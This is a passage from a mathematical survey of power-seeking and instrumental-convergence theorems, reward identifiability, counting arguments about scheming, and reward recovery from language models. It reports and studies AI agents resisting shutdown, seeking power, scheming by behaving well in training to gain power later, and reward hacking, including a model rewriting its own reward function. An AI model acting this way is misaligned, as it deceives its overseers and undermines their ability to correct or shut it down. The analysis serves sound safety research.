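for every state and action. The same L converts the values of every policy under P into its values under Q. Here is a pair of equivalent laws with two states, two actions and γ = 0.8.

| State and action | Probability of state 0 under P | Probability of state 0 under Q |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| State 0, action b | 0.30 | 0.25 |
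| State 1, action a | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| State 1, action b | 0.13 | 0.20 |

In both states, the effect of the choice of action on the next state is 1/0.9 times as large under Q. But for every policy and reward, the difference in value between the two states is 0.9 times as large under Q. The two factors cancel, so every advantage is the same under both laws.

When all the probabilities are positive, the free entries of L give the n(n − 1) dimensions of ambiguity near P. With ten states and four actions per state, 90 of the 360 free parameters remain undetermined.

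The proof that equivalent laws have the same U relies on rewards for which all actions tie. These rewards form a null set, and Batra shows that the observer does not need them. An arbitrarily small bonus can make an optimal policy uniquely optimal, so every reward in a policy's cone is a limit of rewards for which that policy is the only optimum. An observer who knows the optimal policy wherever it is unique can therefore determine the whole cone. The same argument works for any dense set of rewards, such as those with rational values, so a countable set is enough. Batra leaves open how much an observer can learn from finitely many rewards.

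Transition rewards reveal more, for the same reason that they transfer badly. If p and q are different lists of next-state probabilities for an action a in state s, there is a list h with h · p = 0 and h · q = 1. Suppose the agent receives h(s′) for taking a in s and reaching s′, and zero reward otherwise. Then all actions are equally good under p, while a is better than any alternative in s under q. The optimal actions therefore distinguish p from q, provided that s has a second action.

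In a state u with only one action, the transition probabilities can affect optimal choices only in other states. Batra proves that optimal choices can fail to identify these probabilities only if a reward for each visit to u leaves every action in every state optimal. This happens, for example, when the only other state has two actions with identical transition probabilities, so the agent's choice never matters. The condition implies a polynomial equation in the transition probabilities. If there are at least two states and at least one has a choice of actions, some transition laws violate this equation, so transition rewards identify almost every strictly positive transition law. Batra states the result for Lebesgue measure but, as with the rank condition, it also holds in the sense of category.

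## Why "almost all" does not tell us what most rewards favour

The results so far show that certain exceptions are negligible, but not what share of the remaining rewards makes each action optimal. In the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9 and every payment other than x and y equal to zero, waiting is optimal when x is at most 0.9y. If x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the rewards that satisfy this condition fill a triangle of area 0.45. Waiting is therefore optimal with probability 0.45 and stopping with probability 0.55, since ties have probability 0.

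Changing the density can change the probability that waiting is optimal, but not the probability of a tie. Waiting is optimal with probability 0.99 if the density is 2.2 on the triangle and 0.018 on the rest of the square, and with probability 0.01 if those densities are 0.022 and 1.8. The same sets have probability zero under every distribution with a positive density on the square. If neither a set nor its complement is null, the set's probability can be close to 0 under one such distribution and close to 1 under another.

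We cannot tell from area alone whether most rewards favour stopping or waiting, because both regions have infinite area in the whole plane. Topology does not distinguish them either, since each region contains an open set and so neither is meagre. The map that sends (x, y) to (0.9y, x/0.9) swaps the values of stopping and waiting, so it turns each region into the other while preserving both areas and open sets.

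A similar swap exists in every finite MDP with state–action rewards. The optimal values v and the losses g(s, a) from taking each action once together determine the reward. Exchanging the losses of two actions in the same state, while keeping v fixed, gives a one-to-one map of the reward space onto itself. The map is its own inverse and stretches distances by at most a constant factor, so it sends null sets to null sets and open sets to open sets. But it exchanges the rewards that make one action optimal with those that make the other optimal. We therefore cannot use null sets and open sets to show that more rewards favour one action than the other, and need a distribution over rewards or a rule for counting them.

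### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues ask whether most rewards favour keeping options open, because some researchers expect AI agents with very different goals to seek power and resist shutdown. They define "most" by counting permutations. The orbit of a state reward is the set of all rewards obtained by rearranging its values among the states. Most rewards favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. At least half of every orbit then either favours the first option or is indifferent between the two.

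Their opening example has eight states. From the start, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right. Each room has an entrance, a top state and a bottom state, and the agent can go from the entrance to either of the other two. In the right-hand room, it can then stay where it is or switch between top and bottom at any time. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the top state.

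Suppose that going left is better than going right under some reward R. Let R′ be the reward that results from exchanging the values of the two entrances, the two top states and the two bottom states. Every plan on the left has a twin on the right, so

right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′),

where left(R) is the value of the best plan that goes left under R, and the other terms have similar meanings. The outer inequalities hold because the right-hand room offers a twin of each left-hand plan and a few extra plans. So going right is better under R′. The exchange does not affect the value of shutting down, so if left was the best of all three options under R, right is the best under R′. Different rewards R give different rewards R′, and each R′ is in the same orbit as R. Therefore at least as many members of each orbit favour right as favour left.

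The majority can be small or absent. In the orbit of the reward that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, three of the eight members favour right, three favour left and two are ties, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the single nonzero value is −1 instead, two members favour right, one favours left and five are ties. Right has one more because an agent can avoid a bad bottom state forever in the right-hand room but not in the left-hand one.

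If the distribution over reward functions stays the same when states are permuted, a majority in every orbit implies that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. This condition is met when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under other distributions, going left can be more likely to be optimal.

### POWER and the main theorems

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals by

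POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\* is the optimal value for the reward R and the expectation is over a bounded distribution of rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

If the rewards of the eight states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. The bottom state on the right has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the agent can settle in whichever state is better. The bottom state on the left has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9, since the agent can visit the top state only every other step. But if the reward is certain to be 1 for shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutdown has the most POWER. The theorems about POWER therefore also rely on counting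 permutations, here of the whole reward distribution.

Under one theorem, a state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward distributions if its visit distributions include a relabelled copy of the other state's non-dominated ones. A second theorem applies this idea to actions, as in the example with two rooms. It holds at every discount factor but requires strong symmetry, which many environments lack. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, only the cycles in which they can end up need to match. If such an agent could stay forever in either of two states, then for most rewards it does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first, and the same is true of the second. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent cannot leave, so most rewards favour avoiding it. By the same reasoning, most rewards on the final states of the video game Pac-Man favour staying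 alive at first.

The theorems hold even when ties are not negligible, such as for a distribution over rewards that puts all its weight on a single reward with ties, because the proofs pair up permutations. Because almost every reward has a unique optimum, a continuous distribution over rewards makes exactly one visit distribution optimal with probability 1. The visit distributions' probabilities of being optimal then add up to 1.

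Actions that lead to more POWER are also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. Going north lets the agent reach more places, but it is a detour for most rewards. POWER averages the optimal values, so a large gain under a few rewards can outweigh a small loss under many.

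Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems do not support this conjecture. An agent has POWER when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues partly concede this in the original paper, where they say that the link between seeking POWER and disempowering others is not yet formally understood.

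### Decision rules that permutations can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any decision rule that takes a parameter θ, such as a list of rewards, and gives the probability of an outcome in a set A or a set B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. The pairing argument then works as before. If n permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, every orbit has at least n times as many members that make B more likely as members that make A more likely. So at least n/(n + 1) of the members of each orbit make B at least as likely as A.

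In a simplified Pac-Man, the player ends up with a ghost (death), an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises utility avoids the ghost in four of the six. An agent that minimises utility also avoids it in four, and a Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely than not to survive in four. A satisficing agent, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. The paper's caption gives two-thirds for all these rules, but only one-third of the cases strictly favour survival for the satisficer. The theorem covers every rule whose choices depend only on expected utilities.

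Utility minimisers tend to survive, as maximisers do, simply because two outcomes require survival and only one requires death. Death is no worse for a minimiser's aims than for a maximiser's.

The bound is stronger in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the final reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the player holds. A player who stays in the first room can get only a key, while one who leaves can end up with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If the weights make staying optimal, swapping the key's weight with any other item's makes leaving optimal. These three swaps imply that at least three-quarters of each orbit favours leaving or is neutral. The true share may be higher, because a player can also leave and finish with both a key and a sword, which beats a key alone whenever the sword has a positive weight.

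Some rules are not retargetable. A rule that always picks A, for example, ignores its parameters. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the item weights cannot redirect it. Go-Explore explores much better and is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect.

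### What the count depends on

Which action most rewards favour can depend on whether one permutes rewards over actions or over final outcomes. Montezuma's Revenge starts with five available actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to actions and the agent maximises its immediate reward, at least four-fifths of every orbit favours another action or is neutral. But if rewards are assigned to final outcomes, and every other action would kill the player, most rewards favour going down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli give this example, and regard retargetability over actions as both less worrying and less useful in practice.

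The stop-or-wait problem has the same feature. If the payments x and y are both positive and waiting is better, then 0.9y > x. Swapping the payments makes stopping better, because stopping then gives y and waiting gives only 0.9x. Most pairs of positive payments therefore favour stopping. If both payments are negative, delay makes a loss smaller, so most pairs favour waiting. If rewards depend only on the state, waiting is better exactly when the reward in Later exceeds the reward in End, so exactly half of the rearrangements of any three different numbers favour waiting.

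Counting also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most rewards favour entering it. As a rough illustration, if an agent can settle forever in the shutdown state or in any of three others, and their rewards are independent and identically distributed from a continuous distribution, shutdown has the highest long-run average reward with probability 1/4. If the model instead splits shutdown into 97 states with independent rewards from the same distribution, the probability that one of them has the highest average is 97/100.

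Thorstad argues that either answer to this case is awkward. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. In the rough example, giving all 97 states the same random reward brings the probability back to 1/4, but that distribution no longer treats all states alike. Rewards based on features avoid part of the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the permutations apply to four item weights, so the bound of three-quarters depends on the list of items and does not change when the screens are divided more finely.

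### Random desires about whole outcomes

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, starts from random desires instead of orbits. An agent assigns a number to each of finitely many possible worlds, then maximises expected utility. The numbers are drawn independently from continuous distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. For most of the analysis, a world also records which action the agent took, so the agent can care about the action itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might dislike taking a break to seize resources. Gallow calls these "grand world" decisions and criticises Turner and colleagues for starting from "small worlds", which omit such information.

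In a one-off decision, any two actions with different expected consequences are equally likely to be the better one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the outcomes' random utilities, with weights that add up to zero, so its distribution is symmetric around zero. With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be best. If the utilities are normally distributed, actions that leave less to chance are more likely to be best, because averaging over several outcomes makes extreme expected utilities rarer. For instance, suppose one action has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes, with all five outcomes different. The first action is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%.

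In a grand-world decision, every action has some chance of being best. With n actions, that chance is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/4 for three actions and about 0.002 for ten. If we fix one action's expected utility, the events that it beats each of the others are independent, so its chance of being best is the product of its chances of beating each one. Those chances all rise with its expected utility, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages, each of which is 1/2.

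Decisions in stages do produce a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one per day, and can take the current prize or wait for the next. If its desires for the ten resulting worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it waits on the first day with probability 0.9. As with the two rooms, this is because the best of several draws tends to beat a single draw. The same reasoning applies in a simple case where changing its desires would commit the agent to one prize and keeping them would leave a choice of two. Under the same assumption about the draws, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

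Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. A bias towards possible future choices can work against survival. If surviving Russian roulette leads to further choices, while the safe option ends the game, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

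Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. The agent faces a finite decision tree with at least three final outcomes, each of which has a utility. The probability distribution over utilities must stay the same when outcomes are permuted, give positive probability to every set of positive volume, and give zero probability to all outcomes having equal utility. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Four definitions of a "wider" range give different results for a choice between two positions.

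| The more powerful position offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | with probability above 1/2 |
| All the other position's lotteries in the interior of its own set | with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | with probability at least 1/2 |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries in the interior of its own set | with probability above 1/2 |

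When one set of lotteries lies in the interior of the other, "almost all" does tell us which option is better. The larger set contains a lottery that improves on the best one in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The only exceptions are constant utilities, which form a null set. One set can contain the other here because the same outcomes can follow either choice. If every outcome records the choice that led to it, as in Gallow's grand worlds, the two positions share no outcomes, so neither set can contain the other.

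The same assumption supports Tarsney's argument about survival. If a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, survival offers at least as many lotteries. But if an agent cares whether it is dead or merely idle, doing nothing would not give it the same lottery as death. Tarsney allows that agents might be averse to seeking power for its own sake, but replies that someone ignorant of their preferences has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction.

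Even for distributions that treat all outcomes alike, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so as to predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it give any one outcome probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, the best expected value is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the values are 1/3 and 1/2. In both cases, the outcome that differs from the rest is equally likely to be any of the four. Distributions that satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions can come arbitrarily close to either case, so the probability of choosing the first position can be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on the distribution.

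Tarsney concludes that power is a common means to many ends, but that this fact may have little predictive value when real options involve trade-offs. It has more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would then be tempted to seek power unless their alternatives were already very good or seeking it had serious drawbacks.

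Thorstad's remaining objection applies even where the count is clear. In the problem with two rooms, an agent might have a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for the top and bottom states on the left, 1 for those on the right and 0 elsewhere. If only the long-run average matters, shutting down is the sole best choice for about 19% of the permutations of these numbers. This agent still shuts down, because it maximises its own reward. The other 81% matter only if the agent could easily have had one of those rewards instead. Thorstad compares a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one.

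Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely to be specified than others. They also note that designers usually try to write good reward functions, but suggest that ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

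## What the theorems say about the goals of trained agents

A theorem about almost all rewards applies to an AI agent only if something connects that agent to a reward. Suppose an agent can either accept or resist shutdown. By the uniqueness theorem, almost every state–action reward makes one of these actions strictly better than the other. It is tempting to conclude that a trained agent will almost certainly have a preference about shutdown. That conclusion depends on four premises:

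1. A reward function in a finite, fully observed MDP describes the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent's policy is optimal for that reward, or close to optimal.
3. Training selects the reward by a process that gives every null set probability zero.
4. The conclusion of the theorem is the property that matters.

### Which reward describes the agent

The obvious candidate is the reward that engineers used in training, but the trained agent may not pursue it. In policy-gradient methods, the agent tries an action a in state s, and the algorithm then changes the network's weights θ by

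η Â ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where η is a step size and Â estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. The reward determines which actions become more likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or aim at it.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which covers model-free policy-gradient methods, Turner argues that training will not produce agents whose main goal is the reward signal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

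Language models have since learned to exploit flaws in their tests, such as by writing code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that such models find unintended ways to meet a specification, which differs from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. One of the original arguments against it was that an agent would not know about reward early in training, when its goals form, but language models already understand reward before reinforcement learning begins.

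One commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do optimise reward in a weak sense, in that they try hard to "solve the task" and treat the task as something closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended. A network trained with model-free methods could also have learned to plan, and its plans could aim at reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several related motivations, including caring only about the return from the current action and wanting influence in deployment even if that means getting less reward. Agents with these motivations could behave alike in training, so knowing the training reward exactly does not tell us which reward describes the agent outside training.

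"The agent's reward" can also mean any reward that its policy maximises. Every deterministic policy maximises some reward, so in this sense Premise 1 is true even of an agent that always turns left, and we can't use it to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. It becomes useful for prediction only if we restrict the rewards, for example by requiring one simple reward to explain the agent's choices in many environments.

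Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a restriction of this kind. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with different goals. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes with two objects. For each agent, they fitted a single score to every object, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of held-out pairs. Training did not require this consistency, so the result is some evidence that a reward can describe these small agents outside their training environment.

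A different problem is that a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability. Such a policy is optimal in the ordinary sense only if all actions are optimal, which is true only for a null set of rewards. The first three premises therefore cannot all hold exactly for such a model. Adding an entropy or KL term to the objective removes the contradiction, but every reward then has a unique optimal policy, so "almost every" is no longer needed.

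The assumption of finitely many states can hold for a language model, since 50,000 possible tokens give about 10^4699 texts of up to 1,000 tokens. Full observation is harder to satisfy, because the same text could come from a real user or from a safety test. If the states are only texts, the reward cannot depend on which of the two it was, and if the states also include the source, the agent cannot fully observe its state.

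### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and leave learned policies to future work. The difference between optimal and nearly optimal policies matters a great deal for the uniqueness theorem.

In the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9 and x and y uniform between 0 and 1, suppose we accept any policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. Stopping and waiting are then both acceptable whenever |x − 0.9y| ≤ ε. For ε = 0.05, this band covers about 9.9% of the square. Exact ties form a null set, but any tolerance above zero expands it into a region of positive volume.

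If we include randomised policies, every reward function has infinitely many policies within any positive tolerance of the optimum, as long as some state has a choice of actions. This is because value is a continuous function of the action probabilities. For example, at x = 8 and y = 10, waiting is worth 9 and stopping is worth 8, so an agent that stops with probability 0.05 loses only 0.05 in expected value.

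A near-optimal agent can also behave badly in rare situations. The total loss of a policy π is

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σ d^π(s) π(a | s) g(s, a),

where the sum runs over states and actions, d^π(s) is the occupancy of state s from the starting state s₀, and g(s, a) is the loss from taking a once and then acting optimally. A mistake that costs 1 in a state with occupancy 0.0001 lowers the agent's value by only 0.0001. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly in training whatever it does in the rare episodes when someone tries to shut it down.

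We can predict a near-optimal agent's action when the alternatives lose much more than the agent's tolerance allows. The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee such a margin, because it rules out only exact ties. Turner and Tadepalli assume retargetability instead of optimality, but their conclusions are about majorities within orbits.

### How training selects a reward

Engineers train a network with a limited number of weights rather than drawing an agent's goal from a density on reward space. The limit on weights alone can break premise 3. Suppose the learned reward is a smooth function of k weights, and the MDP has m > k state–action pairs. Covering a bounded region of weights takes about 1/ε^k cubes of side ε. The function maps each cube into a region of volume at most Cε^m, for some constant C. The rewards these weights can produce therefore have total volume at most about Cε^(m−k). This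 bound goes to zero with ε, so their volume is zero.

The rewards that the network can represent therefore form a null set. This set is also meagre, because each closed and bounded set of weights produces a closed null set of rewards. In the example with texts of 1,000 tokens, m is far larger than the number of weights in any network. A theorem's conclusion could hold for almost every reward in the full space and still fail for every reward that such a network can represent.

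The theorem may still be provable for almost every choice of weights. If the reward is a real-analytic function of the weights, so is each advantage under a fixed policy. Each advantage is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a null set. Initial weights usually come from a distribution with a density, and under mild conditions the distribution of the weights still has a density after any finite number of gradient steps.

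The resulting preference could still be negligible. Suppose a single weight determines whether the agent favours one action over another, and each training step shrinks that weight by 1%. If the weight's initial value is drawn from a distribution with a density, the weight is nonzero with probability 1 after any finite number of steps, but after 10,000 steps it is about 2 × 10^−44 of its original size. The agent almost surely still has a strict preference, but the preference has no practical effect and disappears in the limit.

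Many exceptional rewards are simple, such as the zero reward or a single goal in the corner of a symmetric grid. Training that favours simple solutions can therefore make exceptions more common, and may give positive probability to the set of exceptions even though that set has zero volume.

Brown and Young's experiments show that training can shape an agent's values in a structured way. Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, and values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. To predict these effects, Brown and Young model each object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. In the model, training on a goal changes the values of its colour and shape until their sum reaches a target.

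In a simple version, all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" values of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red plus, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training splits the missing 0.5 between its two features, raising "red" to 0.75 and "plus" to 0.25. The agent then prefers a blue cross to a blue plus, although its latest goal was a plus. If the order of the stages is reversed, it prefers the blue plus.

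The full model has 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, 190 of which were trained with distracting objects in some mazes. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored order did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered less overall than the example suggests. The evidence comes from one network architecture and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent.

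In this model, four colour values and six shape values determine the values of all 24 test objects. One of those ten numbers is redundant, so the object values lie in a nine-dimensional subspace of the 24-dimensional space of possible values. This subspace is a null set. Neither Lebesgue measure nor Baire category on the full space describes how such agents acquire their preferences.

### A strict preference in an unknown direction

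Even if the first three premises hold, the uniqueness theorem implies only that the agent almost certainly has a preference between accepting shutdown and resisting it. It does not determine which the agent prefers. Similarly, an agent that is patient enough will almost certainly have a unique best policy, but that policy may or may not involve gaining power.

The theorem is more useful to an engineer who wants an agent to be exactly indifferent about shutdown. Indifference requires accepting and resisting shutdown to have equal value, and if the errors in the learned reward have a density, they break this tie with probability 1. Suppose each error is at most 0.001 in size and γ = 0.9. The two values can then differ by at most 0.02. An exactly optimal agent would always choose the better action, while a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would choose it at most 50.5% of the time. How much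 the broken tie matters therefore depends on premise 2.

### Counting arguments about scheming

In the study of AI risk, scheming means behaving well in training as a way to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether ordinary training could produce schemers. One reason to expect them is a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give an agent a reason to scheme, because power is useful for most of them. These goals seem to outnumber the non-scheming goals that also produce good behaviour in training. If training is roughly equally likely to produce any of these goals, it will probably produce a schemer.

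Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to exclude it. This version does not assume that every goal is equally likely. Carlsmith's subjective probability is about 25% that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AIs later. The estimate applies to a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its situation and has gone through standard training on varied, long real-world tasks.

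*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network learns to sort 30 images into two classes from the correct labels of 20. There are 1,024 ways to label the other ten, all consistent with the training data, and only 11 of them get at least nine right. A labelling chosen uniformly at random would therefore do this well about 1% of the time. Real networks often generalise much better, because training does not choose uniformly among the functions that fit the data.

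One reply is that researchers worked hard to find methods that generalise, and nobody has yet done the same to find methods that avoid scheming. Another is that good performance on new examples of a familiar kind is not evidence against scheming, since a schemer would perform well on them too. The objection is also weaker against the hazy version, which requires only that scheming is a live possibility. But without a uniform prior, it is hard to see how a large number of possible schemers could by itself support any particular probability of scheming.

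The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments, which requires that there be no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Such a reason can outweigh the difference in numbers. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 goals that fit the training data lead to scheming. A uniform choice among them produces a schemer 99% of the time. But if training is 1,000 times more likely to select any given non-scheming goal than any given scheming one, the odds of a schemer are 990 to 10,000, a probability of about 9%. A bias towards scheming goals would instead raise the probability above 99%.

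Almost-everywhere theorems can support some steps in an argument about scheming, but not those that involve a count or a probability.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Some goals make scheming the best plan | an example |
| The agent's goal does not make scheming and not scheming exactly equal in value | an almost-everywhere theorem and premises 1 to 3 |
| The learned goal ranks some policies differently from the intended goal | an almost-everywhere theorem and premises 1 and 3 |
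| Most goals that fit the training data favour scheming | a way to measure proportions |
| Training will probably produce a schemer | a probability distribution over the results of training |

The claim about ranking follows from the corollary on hackable rewards, if policies differ in at least two dimensions. But a learned goal can disagree with the intended one about some pair of policies without making scheming worthwhile. And if the set of goals that favour scheming and the set of goals that don't both contain open sets, the theorems cannot show which of the two is larger.

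### Shutdown in a new situation

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proposes a distribution over the results of training. It defines the "training-compatible goal set" as the state rewards for which the agent's actions in its training states are optimal. In its example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

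Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. The shutdown state gives its reward only once. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to some other state that it can reach and keep revisiting. Suppose that V is greater than 1 and all rewards are non-negative.

If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown reward must be higher than the reward in the other state, because the agent would collect the other state's reward V times. If we swap the two rewards, repeatedly visiting the other state becomes better than shutting down. With n such states, the n swaps give n different reward functions. By the retargetability theorem, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in each orbit within the training-compatible set.

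For example, a state where the agent can stay forever meets the condition V > 1 at γ = 0.9 if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. More patient agents therefore tend to have more such states available, which raises the guaranteed share.

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
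- The state and action spaces are finite.
- Rewards are non-negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new one.

The random choice is the hardest to justify. Krakovna and Kramar describe it as a uniform draw, but the set includes every positive multiple of each reward function, so a uniform distribution exists only if we bound the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can't reach the new states from the training states, a uniform draw makes the rewards in the new states independent of everything the agent learned. An agent with such a goal would value the squares of a new CoinRun level at random. The real agent instead ran to the end of the level, as it had in training, and the maze agents preferred objects that resembled their training goals.

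If the agent could reach a new state from a training state by an action it never took, swapping rewards could make that action better than the one it learned. The proof does not address this case and needs a further assumption to exclude it. Requiring non-negative rewards also rules out a common design. In Brown and Young's mazes, each step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −0.1. If all states carry a penalty, shutting down can be the best option because it ends the penalties.

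### Recovering rewards from language models

An observer can try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour instead of assuming a distribution over goals. Several recent studies apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained with a known reward, so that they can compare the reward they recover with the known one. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) study models trained to avoid toxic language. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also studies helpfulness, and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses five reward models.

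| Study | Language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | The recovered rewards classify toxic text with 84% and 89% accuracy |
| Bou and colleagues | seven models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters | For toxicity, the recovered reward prefers the trained model's response in 75% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 77% at 8 billion |
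| Patel and colleagues | four models, from 135 million to 410 million parameters | Retraining one of them with the recovered reward leaves about 6% of responses toxic, against 4% with the true reward |
| Beigi and colleagues | mainly Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters | The rank correlation with the true reward is between 0.81 and 0.89 |

All four compare responses from before and after reinforcement learning. If training used a KL penalty of weight β and reached the exact optimum, the reward for response y to prompt x is

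r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + b(x),

where b(x) can be any function of the prompt. An observer who knows β and has unlimited data can therefore recover the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The term b(x) is the one-step form of potential shaping, and no number of responses can reveal it.

Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains several responses from the original model. Adding b(x) to all the scores for a prompt does not change the result, so the method has exactly the ambiguity in the formula. If β is unknown, the overall scale is ambiguous too. They acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour. When they retrained the original model with the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses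 to those of the trained model 46% to 49% of the time, depending on the reward model. So the recovered rewards led to nearly the same behaviour under the same training procedure.

A reward that predicts preferences well is not necessarily accurate. Patel and colleagues give extra weight to pairs of responses that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They measure error as the distance between the recovered and true scores, after removing differences in shift and scale. Their best predictor of preferences had an error of 0.82, while the corresponding standard method predicted preferences less well but had a lower error, 0.71. The paper describes their best predictor as having the lowest error, but its table contradicts this. The lowest error, 0.63, came from a version that used the true toxicity labels to find mistakes.

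Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, and infer that the distance to the true reward cannot increase. This does not follow, because a smaller set may contain only rewards that are further from the truth. In the max-margin version, the stricter constraints do not even rule out any rankings. Ordinary pairs require θ · d ≥ M, where θ is the list of reward weights and d is the difference between the features of the two responses. Difficult pairs require θ · d ≥ M′, with M′ greater than M. Any θ that satisfies the ordinary constraints also satisfies the stricter ones once we multiply it by M′/M, and the scaling does not change how it ranks responses.

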